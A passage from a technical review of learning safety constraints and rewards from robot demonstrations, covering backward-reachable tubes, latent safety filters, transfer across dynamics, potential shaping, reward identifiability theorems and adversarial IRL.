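where ρ is how often each policy visits s. The unconstrained learner visits every state occasionally, so the numerator is never zero. The expert never enters the tube, so inside it the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. Outside it the expert's frequency is positive and the score is finite. The states with an infinite score are therefore exactly the tube, and the algorithm finds them in a single round.

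This argument assumes an exact solver and an expert who visits every safe state. The second assumption is hard to meet. If the only way into a safe yard led through the wall, the expert would never enter the yard, and the classifier would forbid it. The classifier would also forbid a safe lane that the expert avoided out of habit. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, which builds on the theorem, warns that the learned region becomes too large when experts depart from the assumed controller in safe states. Most human drivers brake well before they have to, so a constraint learned from them would probably extend beyond the tube.

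The theorem also does not account for any preference for small constraints. Forbidding only the wall rules out every trajectory that enters the tube, provided the trajectory continues until the crash. Forbidding the wall and forbidding the tube therefore give the same likelihood in Scobee and Sastry's method. Like several others, their method favours forbidding less, which could lead it to choose the wall over the tube. Qadri and colleagues tested only one algorithm, so it is unclear how far their result extends to the rest of the family.

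For a robot whose dynamics never change, the tube is arguably better to learn than the constraint itself. It shows where the robot has to start braking, and it leaves fewer policies to search. Qadri and colleagues compare it to a value function, which gives the long-run worth of each state. A value function makes good actions easier to compute than a reward function does, but it is harder to reuse under other dynamics.

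### A description without speed

If a software update leaves the car with a reading of distance but none of speed, the failure set can still be expressed, because distance alone determines whether the car has hit the wall. The tube also depends on speed. Five metres from the wall, the car with the better brakes will certainly crash if it is travelling at 10 m/s, but at 5 m/s it can stop in 2.5 m. Both states have the same distance reading, so the tube cannot be expressed in terms of distance alone.

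If the car never exceeds 10 m/s, forbidding every distance below 10 m rules out every state in which a crash is unavoidable, but it also forbids driving at 2 m/s within that distance, even though the car then needs only 0.4 m to stop. A limit of 0.4 m is right for a car moving at 2 m/s, but it lets a car moving at 10 m/s continue until it can no longer avoid a crash.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove a general version of this trade-off. They study filters that approve or refuse a robot's actions based on a compressed, learned description of its situation. They group cases with similar descriptions and actions into cells, and define the *overlap* as the share of safe cases whose cell also contains an unsafe one. To refuse every recorded unsafe case, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse at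 least that share of the safe ones.

Their experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The camera images showed the block, but the planner's learned description did not retain it, and the overlap was 96 to 97 per cent. A second description, trained only on labels of safe and unsafe actions, reduced the overlap to between 44 and 46 per cent. The researchers then trained a finer-grained filter on each description and set both to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions. The filter trained on the description that omitted the block refused 30 per cent of safe actions, while the other refused 16 per cent. It also accepted 15 per cent of the hazards that the block caused, compared with 3 per cent for the other. The missing variable was an obstacle's position rather than a speed, and the results come from a single environment. Still, the filter was both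 too strict and too lax, as the braking example would suggest.

How much a missing variable matters depends on how far it can range. The central requirement in *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) is that a valid rule must allow for the worst hidden state compatible with the current reading. If the harm a hidden variable can cause is bounded, a finite margin is enough, as 10 m was for a car limited to 10 m/s. Otherwise no margin works. The paper's example is a cart that balances a pole on a track, described only by the pole's angle and rate of turn. In two simulated runs these readings were identical throughout, yet one cart left the track at one end after 1.8 seconds and the other left it at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

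### Learning one constraint from many tasks

To test the theorem, Qadri and colleagues used an algorithm from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023). Kim and colleagues designed it to handle safe states that the expert never visits. Experts with many different destinations visit more states than one who only drives from A to B. If they all obey the same constraint, any state that one of them enters must be allowed.

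The algorithm is a game between a set of policies and a constraint. In each round it trains one policy per task to earn as much of that task's reward as it can without breaking the current constraint. If a policy breaks the constraint, the penalty for doing so goes up. The algorithm then picks a new constraint c that makes

Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)]

as large as possible, where J is the expected total cost, πₖ is the learner's policy for task k and πₖᴱ is the expert's. In other words, it looks for the rule that the learners break most and the experts least. The calculation includes policies from earlier rounds, and only constraints that every expert satisfies are eligible.

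In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze to ten different goals. It could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks, while a network trained on all ten together recovered approximately the right maze.

Exact recovery is far more demanding. Kim and colleagues show that it requires as many independent expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 648 for a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves. They offer a weaker guarantee that, given enough tasks, the learned constraint yields policies nearly as safe and rewarding as the experts', on average over new tasks of the same kind. These new tasks differ only in their rewards. The guarantee does not cover new dynamics because the method assumes that all tasks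 share the same dynamics.

### The simulated car

Qadri and colleagues applied this algorithm to a simulated car described by its position and heading. The car had to travel between varied starting points and goals without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1. They built an agile version and a less agile one, and collected about 200 demonstrations from experts who knew where the obstacle was. For comparison, they computed each car's true tube with a standard numerical solver on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states.

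The two cars differ in how well they can resist being pushed. Each moves forward at 0.6 by default, and its controls can change that speed by up to 1.5 in the agile car and 0.7 in the other. The agile car can therefore reverse at up to 0.9, while the other can reverse at only 0.1. A disturbance can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis, so when facing the obstacle, only the agile car can back away faster than the disturbance pushes it forward.

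The true tube was larger for the less agile car, and so was the learned constraint. In the published plots, each learned region resembles the corresponding tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the map that the experts seldom visited. More tasks would have helped, but each additional task requires training a separate policy in every round.

The numerical evidence is weaker than the pictures. Qadri and colleagues plot accuracy, precision, recall and a combined score, averaged over three random seeds. According to the caption, these scores compare the learned region with the failure set, but in the text they cite the scores as evidence that the region matches the tube. The two sets differ for the less agile car, so the scores do not show which one the algorithm found.

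If a robot can stop or turn away at once, its tube is the same as its failure set. Qadri and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers, who often tested agile systems, took the learned constraint for the true one. More recent tests can also fail to distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues scored the constraints they learned in four mazes by comparing the learned and true forbidden regions on a map of positions, with the speed set to zero. Their method did much better than earlier ones, with an average overlap of 71 per cent of the regions' combined area, against 43 per cent for the main rival. But a stationary robot outside an obstacle can stay there, so at zero speed a perfect tube and a perfect map of the obstacles would receive the same score.

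The follow-up on control barrier functions includes one system that can stop anywhere and an inverted pendulum, which can't. In the pendulum test, the learned constraint flagged most failure states and states that led to failure, as the theorem predicts, though the comparison was made by eye. With a safety filter trained on labels from the learned constraint, the pendulum failed in 0.2 per cent of runs. With the same approach, a simulated quadrotor crashed in 17 per cent of runs, compared with 1.5 per cent when the filter was trained on true labels.

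### Transfer between more and less agile systems

Qadri and colleagues use mathematical arguments to analyze what happens when a robot trains under a constraint that came from a more or less agile robot, but they report no measurements. They assume that the robots share the same state variables and that the tube of a less agile robot contains the tube of a more agile one. The braking example satisfies both assumptions.

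| Demonstrator's brakes | New car's brakes | Learned limit at 10 m/s | Distance the new car needs | Extra caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost instant | 2 m/s² | About 0 m | 25 m | None |
| 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 10 m | 25 m | None |
| 2 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 25 m | 10 m | 15 m |

In the first row, the demonstrator's tube is the wall itself, so the lemma applies directly. The new car works out its own braking distance and faces no unnecessary restriction. In the last row, the new car has to stay 15 m further back than its brakes require, which may make the task impossible. A new car that starts 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s could easily stop, but it is already in a forbidden state, so no policy can satisfy the constraint.

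The middle row is a transfer from a moderately agile system to a less agile one. Qadri and colleagues conclude that this is over-conservative too, but their assumptions imply otherwise. Suppose the new car starts braking 25 m from the wall at 10 m/s. While it brakes, its distance from the wall at speed v is v²/4, which is more than the v²/10 that the imported rule requires. If it starts any closer at that speed, it hits the wall with or without the rule. The rule therefore excludes only policies that the wall already excludes. The transfer could be over-conservative if neither tube contained the other, for instance if one car braked better and the other steered better.

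The "None" entry in the table holds only if the new car plans ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes. If its software only checks whether the current state is forbidden, the car in the middle row passes the check at 10 m/s and 12 m from the wall, even though a crash is already certain. With such software, the risky transfer is from a car with better brakes to one with worse brakes.

### Intersecting constraints from different dynamics

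Qadri and colleagues propose collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each system, and forbidding only the states that all of the constraints forbid. Each learned constraint is a tube that contains the failure set, so their intersection contains it too. The intersection also excludes any state from which at least one system could avoid failure.

How much this helps depends on the mix of systems. For the two cars, the intersection of d < v²/4 and d < v²/10 is d < v²/10, the tube of the car with the better brakes. When tubes are nested, the most agile demonstrator alone determines the result. Systems with different strengths help more, because a car that steers well and a car that brakes well can each remove states from the intersection that the other cannot. States from which no demonstrator can avoid violating the constraint remain forbidden.

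But the intersection need not shrink all the way to the failure set. By the argument for the middle row, an imported constraint works as well for the new robot as the failure set itself, as long as it contains the failure set and lies inside the robot's own tube. If the tubes are nested, one demonstrator at least as agile as the new robot is enough.

Learning errors are a greater worry. Intersecting the learned constraints corrects those that are too strict, because one expert's visit is enough to clear a state. But if even one constraint omits a real danger, the intersection omits it too. If five learned constraints each omitted a given danger 5 per cent of the time, independently, their intersection would omit it about 23 per cent of the time.

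Kim and colleagues' maze experiment gives some reason to doubt that constraints can be combined after training. They learned a separate constraint for each of the ten goals, then tried averaging the constraints and taking their maximum. Neither method produced a usable map. But the maximum forbids a state if any of the constraints does, whereas an intersection forbids a state only if all of them do. The constraints also came from different tasks under the same dynamics, not from different dynamics. The experiment still suggests training one constraint on all the data together, though the existing algorithm would need changes to handle several dynamics at once.

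Later work comes close to the proposal without carrying it out. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) recovers the same constraint from demonstrations with a quadcopter and, separately, with a simple point mass that the controls accelerate directly. The two results could be intersected, but the experiments instead compare each with a random-sampling baseline. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards, building on earlier proofs that demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics can yield a reward that transfers. Its algorithm first cycles through the available dynamics, then requests demonstrations where they would most reduce its uncertainty. The number of demonstrations it needs for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of dynamics available. Nobody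 appears to have shown the same for constraints, but choosing dynamics this way would avoid collecting demonstrations from a second car whose tube merely contains the first one's.

### Features that do not depend on the dynamics

The second proposal is to learn the constraint over features that mean the same thing for every system, such as the distance to the nearest tree. Qadri and colleagues note that claims about transferable rewards often assume such features, whereas their own experiment used the raw state. They also require that the new system be able to match the expert's behaviour, as measured by those features.

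In the braking example, this means removing speed before the algorithm runs, which has a different effect from removing it afterwards, the step that ruined the tube. A classifier that receives only distance can forbid a given distance only if no expert ever came that close at any speed. If some recordings show cars creeping up to the wall, only the wall itself remains forbidden. If every car in the recordings approached at 10 m/s and turned back in time, the classifier will forbid a wide strip in front of the wall, which is the tube in another form. The choice of features therefore works only if the demonstrations are suitably varied.

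Some experiments support the first half of this idea. Kim and colleagues restricted the constraint for their four-legged robot to a linear function of position in one test and of velocity in another, and both times the learned limit converged to the true one. Zhang and colleagues specified that the constraint was a threshold on position and gave their algorithm a single demonstration. For a simulated running robot it returned −2.98 when the true value was −3, but for a four-legged one it returned −2.05. These tests did not measure how a robot with different dynamics would perform under the learned limit.

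Two robot studies come closer to a real transfer. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints as logical formulas about the order of events. In simulation, it learned a constraint to keep a peg in stable contact with a surface, which was then used on a real robot with the hole at slopes of −25, 60 and 90 degrees. The paper presents this test as qualitative, so there is no violation rate to compare across dynamics. *Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) moved a manipulation system to a different robot arm by replacing only the arm model in its motion planner. The new arm succeeded in 68 per cent of trials with constraints and 75 per cent without. That is encouraging for storing the rule separately from the machine, but the system generates its constraints from written task descriptions, so they never contained a demonstrator's tube.

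## How much do demonstrations determine about a reward?

A constraint learned from a car's driving depends partly on how well that car could steer and brake. Learned rewards also depend on the demonstrator's dynamics, but researchers have worked out much more of the mathematics for rewards than for constraints, and have since extended some of it to costs. A robot with different wheels can't copy the expert's movements, but it could pursue the same goal if inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) determined the expert's reward closely enough.

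### Potential shaping

Many rewards fit the same behaviour because the best behaviour depends on the total reward, not on when each part arrives. Suppose a courier receives a bonus when entering a street and repays it with interest when leaving. This arrangement makes no route better or worse, so an observer cannot infer the bonus from the courier's choice of route.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described such changes in 1999 and called them *potential shaping*. A function Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state, and the new reward is

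r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, the deduction at each step cancels the bonus from the step before. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no action can change the starting state s₀.

Suppose a robot is either in an aisle or at a dock, and earns 1 for each step that it starts at the dock. Button 1 keeps it where it is, and button 2 moves it to the other place. With γ = 0.9, staying at the dock forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and starting from the aisle is worth 9. The last column of the table uses these two values as the potentials.

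| Place | Button | Next place | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | 1 | Aisle | 0 | −0.9 |
| Aisle | 2 | Dock | 0 | 0 |
| Dock | 1 | Dock | 1 | 0 |
| Dock | 2 | Aisle | 1 | −0.9 |

Under both rewards, the best policy is to press button 2 in the aisle and button 1 at the dock, so we can't use recordings of this robot to tell the rewards apart.

Suppose a new robot has its buttons wired the other way round. Under the true reward, it should press button 1 in the aisle to reach the dock and then keep pressing button 2 to stay there, which earns 9. The shaped reward still subtracts 0.9 for button 1 in the aisle and nothing for button 2, which now amounts to a penalty for pressing a different button from the expert. The new robot therefore stays in the aisle, pressing button 2 forever, and earns a true reward of zero.

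The failure depends on how the learner stores the reward. The last column has one number for each place and button, so the old wiring is built into it. If the reward kept the next place as an input, the bonus γΦ(s′) would depend on where the robot actually ended up, the bonuses would cancel as before, and the new robot would go to the dock. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves more generally that two rewards that differ by potential shaping rank all policies in the same order under every transition law, provided the discount factor does not change.

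For rewards over states and actions, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward that fits a given expert. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus with weight λ. The rewards that fit the expert's policy π are then

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where T gives the transition probabilities, the sum runs over next states, and v can be any function of the state. In a problem with 1,000 states, even unlimited recordings leave 1,000 numbers undetermined.

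### Rewards that depend on the next state

Keeping the next state as an input protects against shaping but allows a different ambiguity. When an action has several possible outcomes, the expert's behaviour depends only on the action's average reward. A learner can therefore raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another, keeping the average the same, without changing the fit to the demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls this S′-redistribution.

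Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid. A robot that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and its other three actions slip in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any of the three rightward moves and −1 for any of the three leftward ones. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the left. On average, both give 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. On a dry grid, where the robot always moves straight, it would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

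Skalse and colleagues proved that the two rewards can disagree without limit. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the source and target dynamics, R₁ the true reward, and L(s, a) any function at all. Then there is a reward R₂ with the same average as R₁ for every state and action under τ₁, but for which

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = L(s, a) under τ₂, wherever τ₁(s, a) ≠ τ₂(s, a).

The proof amounts to solving two linear equations. Suppose an action has a true average reward of 1 and two possible outcomes, with odds of 50–50 in the source and 60–40 in the target. Rewards of −504 and 506 for the two outcomes also average 1 in the source but average −100 in the target.

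Skalse and Abate apply this to IRL, for any model of the expert that ignores redistribution, as all the standard ones do. If τ₂ differs from τ₁ at all, there are two rewards that produce the same behaviour under τ₁, according to the model, but have different best policies under τ₂. Whatever the expert did, the rewards that fit the recordings lie up to 1 apart in the target, where 1 is the greatest possible distance, even if the dynamics differ only slightly and in a single state.

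A parallel pair of theorems covers a change in the discount factor, where potential shaping causes the problem. Suppose an agent can go straight from its start to a goal or stop at a halfway point first. The source discount factor is 0.9, and a learner adds 90 to the reward for reaching the halfway point and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it. The two changes cancel in the source, because the deduction comes one step later and is discounted to 0.9 × 100 = 90. With a discount factor of 0.8, the deduction is worth only 80, so the detour looks better by 10 than it should. Larger additions and deductions could outweigh any true reward.

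These theorems assume that the recordings show the expert's policy in every state, but recordings can't show it in states the expert could not reach. Skalse and colleagues note that if the source and target have very different reachable states, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward will mostly depend on the algorithm's *inductive bias*, its built-in preference among rewards that fit equally well. A neural network still outputs a number for an unfamiliar state, but that number reflects how engineers built and trained the network, not what the expert wanted.

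All of the negative theorems describe the worst case. They prove that a misleading reward fits the demonstrations, not that an algorithm would return it. An algorithm with a bias toward small numbers would be unlikely to return −504 and 506. Skalse and Abate argue that such a bias helps only if the true reward fits it.

The theorems about changed dynamics also require rewards that depend on the next state. If the true reward depends only on the state and action, and the learner considers only such rewards, redistribution is impossible and the theorems don't apply. But the learner can still add a potential to the reward by averaging the potential over the old dynamics, as in the button example.

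### State-only rewards and adversarial IRL

Restricting the reward further, so that it depends only on the state, also removes this ambiguity. In the button example, a state-only reward must give both buttons the same reward in each place, which rules out the last column. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) prove in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the true reward is state-only, any state-only reward that explains the expert's behavior differs from it by a constant and therefore works under all dynamics.

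The proof assumes that a chain of links connects every pair of states in the source dynamics, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. This condition fails on a one-way track where each state has a single successor, because the expert never makes a choice that could reveal anything about the reward.

Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must be state-only. This holds for rewards over states and actions. It fails if the reward can also depend on the next state, because potential-based shaping can then add bonuses that cancel under any dynamics.

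Their algorithm, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains a classifier to judge whether the expert or the learner took a given step. The classifier's output is

D(s, a, s′) = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), with f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where π is the learner's current policy and g and h are neural networks. The policy then trains to make its steps look like the expert's, and the two stages alternate. The network h is there to absorb any potential shaping, so that g can hold the reward itself. With deterministic dynamics and a state-only true reward, the ideal solution for g is the true reward plus a constant, and for h it is the value of each state plus a constant. Engineers then discard h and train a new policy on g in the target setting.

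Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward. A version whose reward also depended on the action recovered a shaped reward, which led to policies only marginally better than random under new dynamics.

In a simulated maze, the agent had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The rewards that depended on actions encouraged the agent to take its old path, which was now blocked.

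In the hardest test, a four-legged robot had to move forwards after the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. With a policy trained on the state-only reward, the robot turned around and crawled with its hind legs. This policy scored 130 on average over five runs, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for one copied from the undamaged robot. The copied policy could still be run on the damaged robot, so its inputs and outputs had stayed the same. The test therefore changed the robot's dynamics but not its state representation.

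Restricting the reward to depend only on states can hurt performance. When the task was to imitate an expert running robot, with no transfer, state-only AIRL scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840, perhaps because the true reward for that task also depends on the robot's actions. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, avoid the restriction by mapping states and actions into a learned space, meant to contain as little information about the dynamics as possible, and learning the reward there. They tested this on four simulated robot tasks with changed dynamics. Since the map takes the original states and actions as inputs, a robot with different sensors could not use it directly.

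### Demonstrations under two sets of dynamics

A second expert's demonstrations can rule out rewards that fit the first expert's. In the button example, an expert with the new wiring presses button 1 in the aisle, which is never optimal under the shaped reward. Cao and colleagues proved that if two experts have the same reward over states and actions, their demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments determine it up to a constant. Demonstrations under two different discount factors can also be enough.

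*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "sufficiently different" means here.

According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions*, the reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. Let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Put the blocks I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, and stack one such pair for each action. The experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

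rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. Each environment contributes one unknown value per state, which makes 2|S| unknowns, and no behaviour can reveal a constant added to every reward. For the two wirings of the button robot, the matrix has four rows and four columns and its rank is 3, so the test succeeds.

In some problems, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an *exogenous* variable, such as the weather, which changes independently of the agent's actions and the other variables. An expert who loves sunshine behaves the same as one who hates it, because no action affects the weather. This ambiguity is harmless while the agent can't control the variable. It could matter if a new agent can, such as a robot with an arm that can open a warehouse door that used to open on a timer.

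Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few chosen features makes it easier to identify, because there are fewer unknowns. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this case. They also warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors, so a test on estimated transition probabilities can give the wrong answer.

### Angles between dynamics

The rank test also assumes perfect knowledge of both experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly the test can fail without that knowledge. The paper's example has two states, 0 and 1, two actions, and a true reward of 1 for each step in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises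 it by a small amount β.

The experts' actions make almost no difference in either environment, so their behaviour is nearly random. It fits the true reward only slightly better than the exact opposite, −1 for each step in state 1. Still, the pair passes the rank test for every β above zero.

In a third environment, the agent can choose to remain in state 0 or move to state 1, where it then stays forever. An agent trained on the reversed reward mostly remains in state 0. Averaged over the two starting states, its discounted total falls short of the best possible by about 4.81, and the whole loss comes from starts in state 0. (The transition law as printed places the choice in state 1, but the version described here is the one that yields 4.81.)

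Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with the angle between two subspaces. Under given dynamics, the changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same form a subspace, like a line or plane through the origin. Recordings from one environment place the true reward near a shifted copy of that environment's subspace, and recordings from another place it near a shifted copy of a differently tilted subspace. If the two copies cross at a wide angle, the region near both is small. If they are almost parallel, the region is long and thin, and rewards far from the true one fit both experts.

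Adding a constant never changes behaviour, so the subspaces always share one direction and the first angle between them is zero. The second angle, θ₂, is the one that matters. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, the loss under any new dynamics is at most

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where η and σ are constants of the problem. For the button robot and its rewired twin, θ₂ is about 84 degrees. If the second robot's buttons swapped roles on only 5 per cent of presses, the rank test would still succeed, but θ₂ would be about 3 degrees and the bound more than 600 times weaker, with the constants unchanged.

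The constants in the bound can be large enough to make the guarantee useless in practice. With the usual entropy bonus, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards up to 1 and a bonus weight of 1, two of the factors alone multiply to about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the factor tends to be large and say their conditions are sufficient for the worst case but not necessary. Their experiments are more encouraging. They learned rewards from two experts on a grid, each with a different wind direction, then tested the rewards with a third wind direction and with the actions shuffled. The rewards transferred better when stronger wind widened the angle between the experts' dynamics.

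Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward inferred from a single expert transfers to sufficiently similar dynamics with limited loss. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that even a tiny change in dynamics rules out any guarantee, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards of limited size that depend only on the state and action, and they measure the loss in absolute terms. Skalse and Abate allow rewards that depend on the next state and rescale them before comparing, so an error in a very small reward can count as a total error.

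### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If different dynamics reveal different parts of the reward, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. After an initial pass through the available dynamics, Villin and colleagues estimate how much each could still reveal, based on the curvature of the best achievable value as the reward changes. If the curvature is high in some direction, a small change in the reward would visibly alter the expert's behaviour, so a few demonstrations are enough to measure the reward in that direction. If it is zero, no number of demonstrations under those dynamics would help. For the next demonstration, the algorithm chooses dynamics with high curvature in directions that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

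For the available dynamics, the bound on the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. For any other dynamics, the bound has a second term for the parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal. More demonstrations do not reduce this second term.

In a test with 100 random mazes of 49 squares each, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. The claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. However, the version that achieved it skipped the initial pass that the proofs require. The version with the pass caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

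The algorithm often chose mazes with no solution. When walls blocked off every goal, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all reachable squares had the same reward.

Villin and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics, after 100 demonstrations on randomly generated problems. The table gives the worst-case loss when the training dynamics differed from one another by uneven amounts.

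| Method | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial pass | 0.126 |
| Active choice after an initial pass | 0.136 |
| Cycling through the dynamics | 0.196 |
| Copying the expert's actions under one set of dynamics | 0.200 |
| IRL under one set of dynamics | 0.244 |

With a single set of dynamics, learning a reward did worse than copying the expert, although the usual argument for learning a reward is that it transfers. When the training dynamics were about equally different from one another, actively choosing among them helped little, with a loss of 0.029 compared with 0.032 for cycling through them.

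### When the description changes

All of these guarantees compare the same states under different dynamics. The rank test places two transition tables side by side, which makes sense only if each row refers to the same state and action in both. After a known recoding, an engineer can put the rows back in order. Merging or splitting states is harder to handle because it changes the transition table itself.

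Suppose a robot's brakes always hold on a dry floor and hold half the time on a wet one. A new sensor can't detect water, so wet and dry aisles merge into one state, "aisle". At a site where 20 per cent of the floor is wet, the brakes hold 90 per cent of the time in that state. At a site where 60 per cent is wet, they hold 70 per cent of the time. The transition probabilities between described states therefore differ between the sites, even though the brakes are the same. They can also change with the policy, because where the robot drives affects how often it is on wet floor, so there is no fixed transition table to use in the test.

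A learner that still assumes a fixed transition table has the wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that when rewards depend on the next state, even a slight error in the assumed dynamics removes the guarantee that the inferred reward has the correct optimal policies, both in the source and in any target.

When a state is split, the expert may never have visited some of the new states. Suppose a better sensor divides "dock" into "empty dock" and "dock with a person". An engineer can give both the old reward for "dock", and if the true reward ignores people, the problem becomes a change of dynamics over the finer states. But checking the rank or the angle would require the source's transition table for the finer states, which the old sensor could not distinguish. If a network takes the new readings directly, its output for "dock with a person" may depend almost entirely on its inductive bias.

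Whether a reward is state-only can depend on how the state is described. For example, a penalty for crossing a painted line depends on the state alone if the robot's software records "just crossed the line" as a state variable, but on two successive positions if it doesn't. Skalse and colleagues note that adding state variables can turn a next-state reward into a state-only one, but that the recordings may not contain those variables. If a software update dropped the line-crossing variable, the theorem of Fu and colleagues would no longer cover the penalty, and the negative theorems about next-state rewards would apply instead.

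Features can avoid part of this problem. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the learner can already compute from states and actions. If a new robot can compute the same features, it can reuse the weights. Small errors in the features would cause only a limited loss of reward. If the errors change each step's reward by at most e, the total over H steps changes by at most He, and the policy that looks best has a true total reward within 2He of the best possible. For 100 steps and e = 0.01, the loss is at most 2.

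It is hard to know e for situations the old sensors never recorded. In the experiments by Villin and colleagues, the features were labels for the individual states and actions, so a state missing from the list would have no learned weight. They suggest learning the features with a neural network in future work. None of these papers bounds the loss when the learner must also infer from data how the old features correspond to the new readings.

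## Is a separate constraint safer to transfer than a penalty in the reward?

Demonstrations leave much of a reward undetermined, including how heavily the expert would penalise a forbidden state. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by keeping the prohibition out of the reward. The robot then maximises the task reward r while keeping a separate cost c within a budget. The alternative is to add a *reward correction* Δr(s, a), which is negative where the expert refused to go, and have the robot maximise r + Δr. Both methods can reproduce the expert's behaviour in the source setting, but they can produce different behaviour when the reward or the dynamics change.

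### The case for a reward correction

A correction to the reward is easier to learn than a separate constraint. Most ICRL algorithms, including Kim and colleagues' game, run three nested searches for a policy, the size of the penalty and the constraint. The policy maximises r − λc, where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of cost c.

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) points out that the policy depends only on the product λc. If the set of candidate cost functions contains every positive multiple of each function in it, an algorithm can learn this product directly and skip the search for λ. Constraint inference then reduces to ordinary IRL with part of the reward already known. Anwar and colleagues' network does not meet this condition, because its output is limited to the range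 from 0 to 1.

Hugessen and colleagues compared this approach with a standard ICRL method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay on one side of a line. They measured the reward before the first violation and the share of episodes with a violation. The basic version had fewer violations than the ICRL method on most measures. An improved version, which among other things penalised any cost on the expert's own steps, also collected significantly more reward. On one robot, its violations stayed near zero even when 80 per cent of the demonstrations broke the constraint. However, results varied widely between runs, and the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues claim only that the simpler approach is competitive.

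A correction does not guarantee safety even where it was learned. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a post that accompanies the paper, describes a small simulated car with a reward for speed and a learned correction for leaving its lane. On the larger of two circuits, the car spent nearly twice as much of its time in the lane as a car with the speed reward alone. Cars with a hand-designed reward stayed in the lane more but hardly moved forward. The best policy from the smaller circuit later drove a real car around a similar track a few times, but this transferred the finished policy, not the correction.

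### A penalty that is only just large enough

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correction that works in the source and fails in the target. Two paths lead to a goal. The dangerous path earns 2 but passes through a forbidden state, and the safe path earns 1. The expert takes the safe path, so a correction fits the demonstrations if it lowers the dangerous path's reward by more than 1. The paper writes this correction as −1 − β, where β is any positive number. In the target, the dangerous path's reward rises by β and the safe path's falls by β. The table shows the result when β is 0.1.

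| Setting and method | Dangerous path | Safe path | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, no correction | 2 | 1 | Dangerous |
| Source, correction of −1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | Safe |
| Target, correction of −1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Dangerous |
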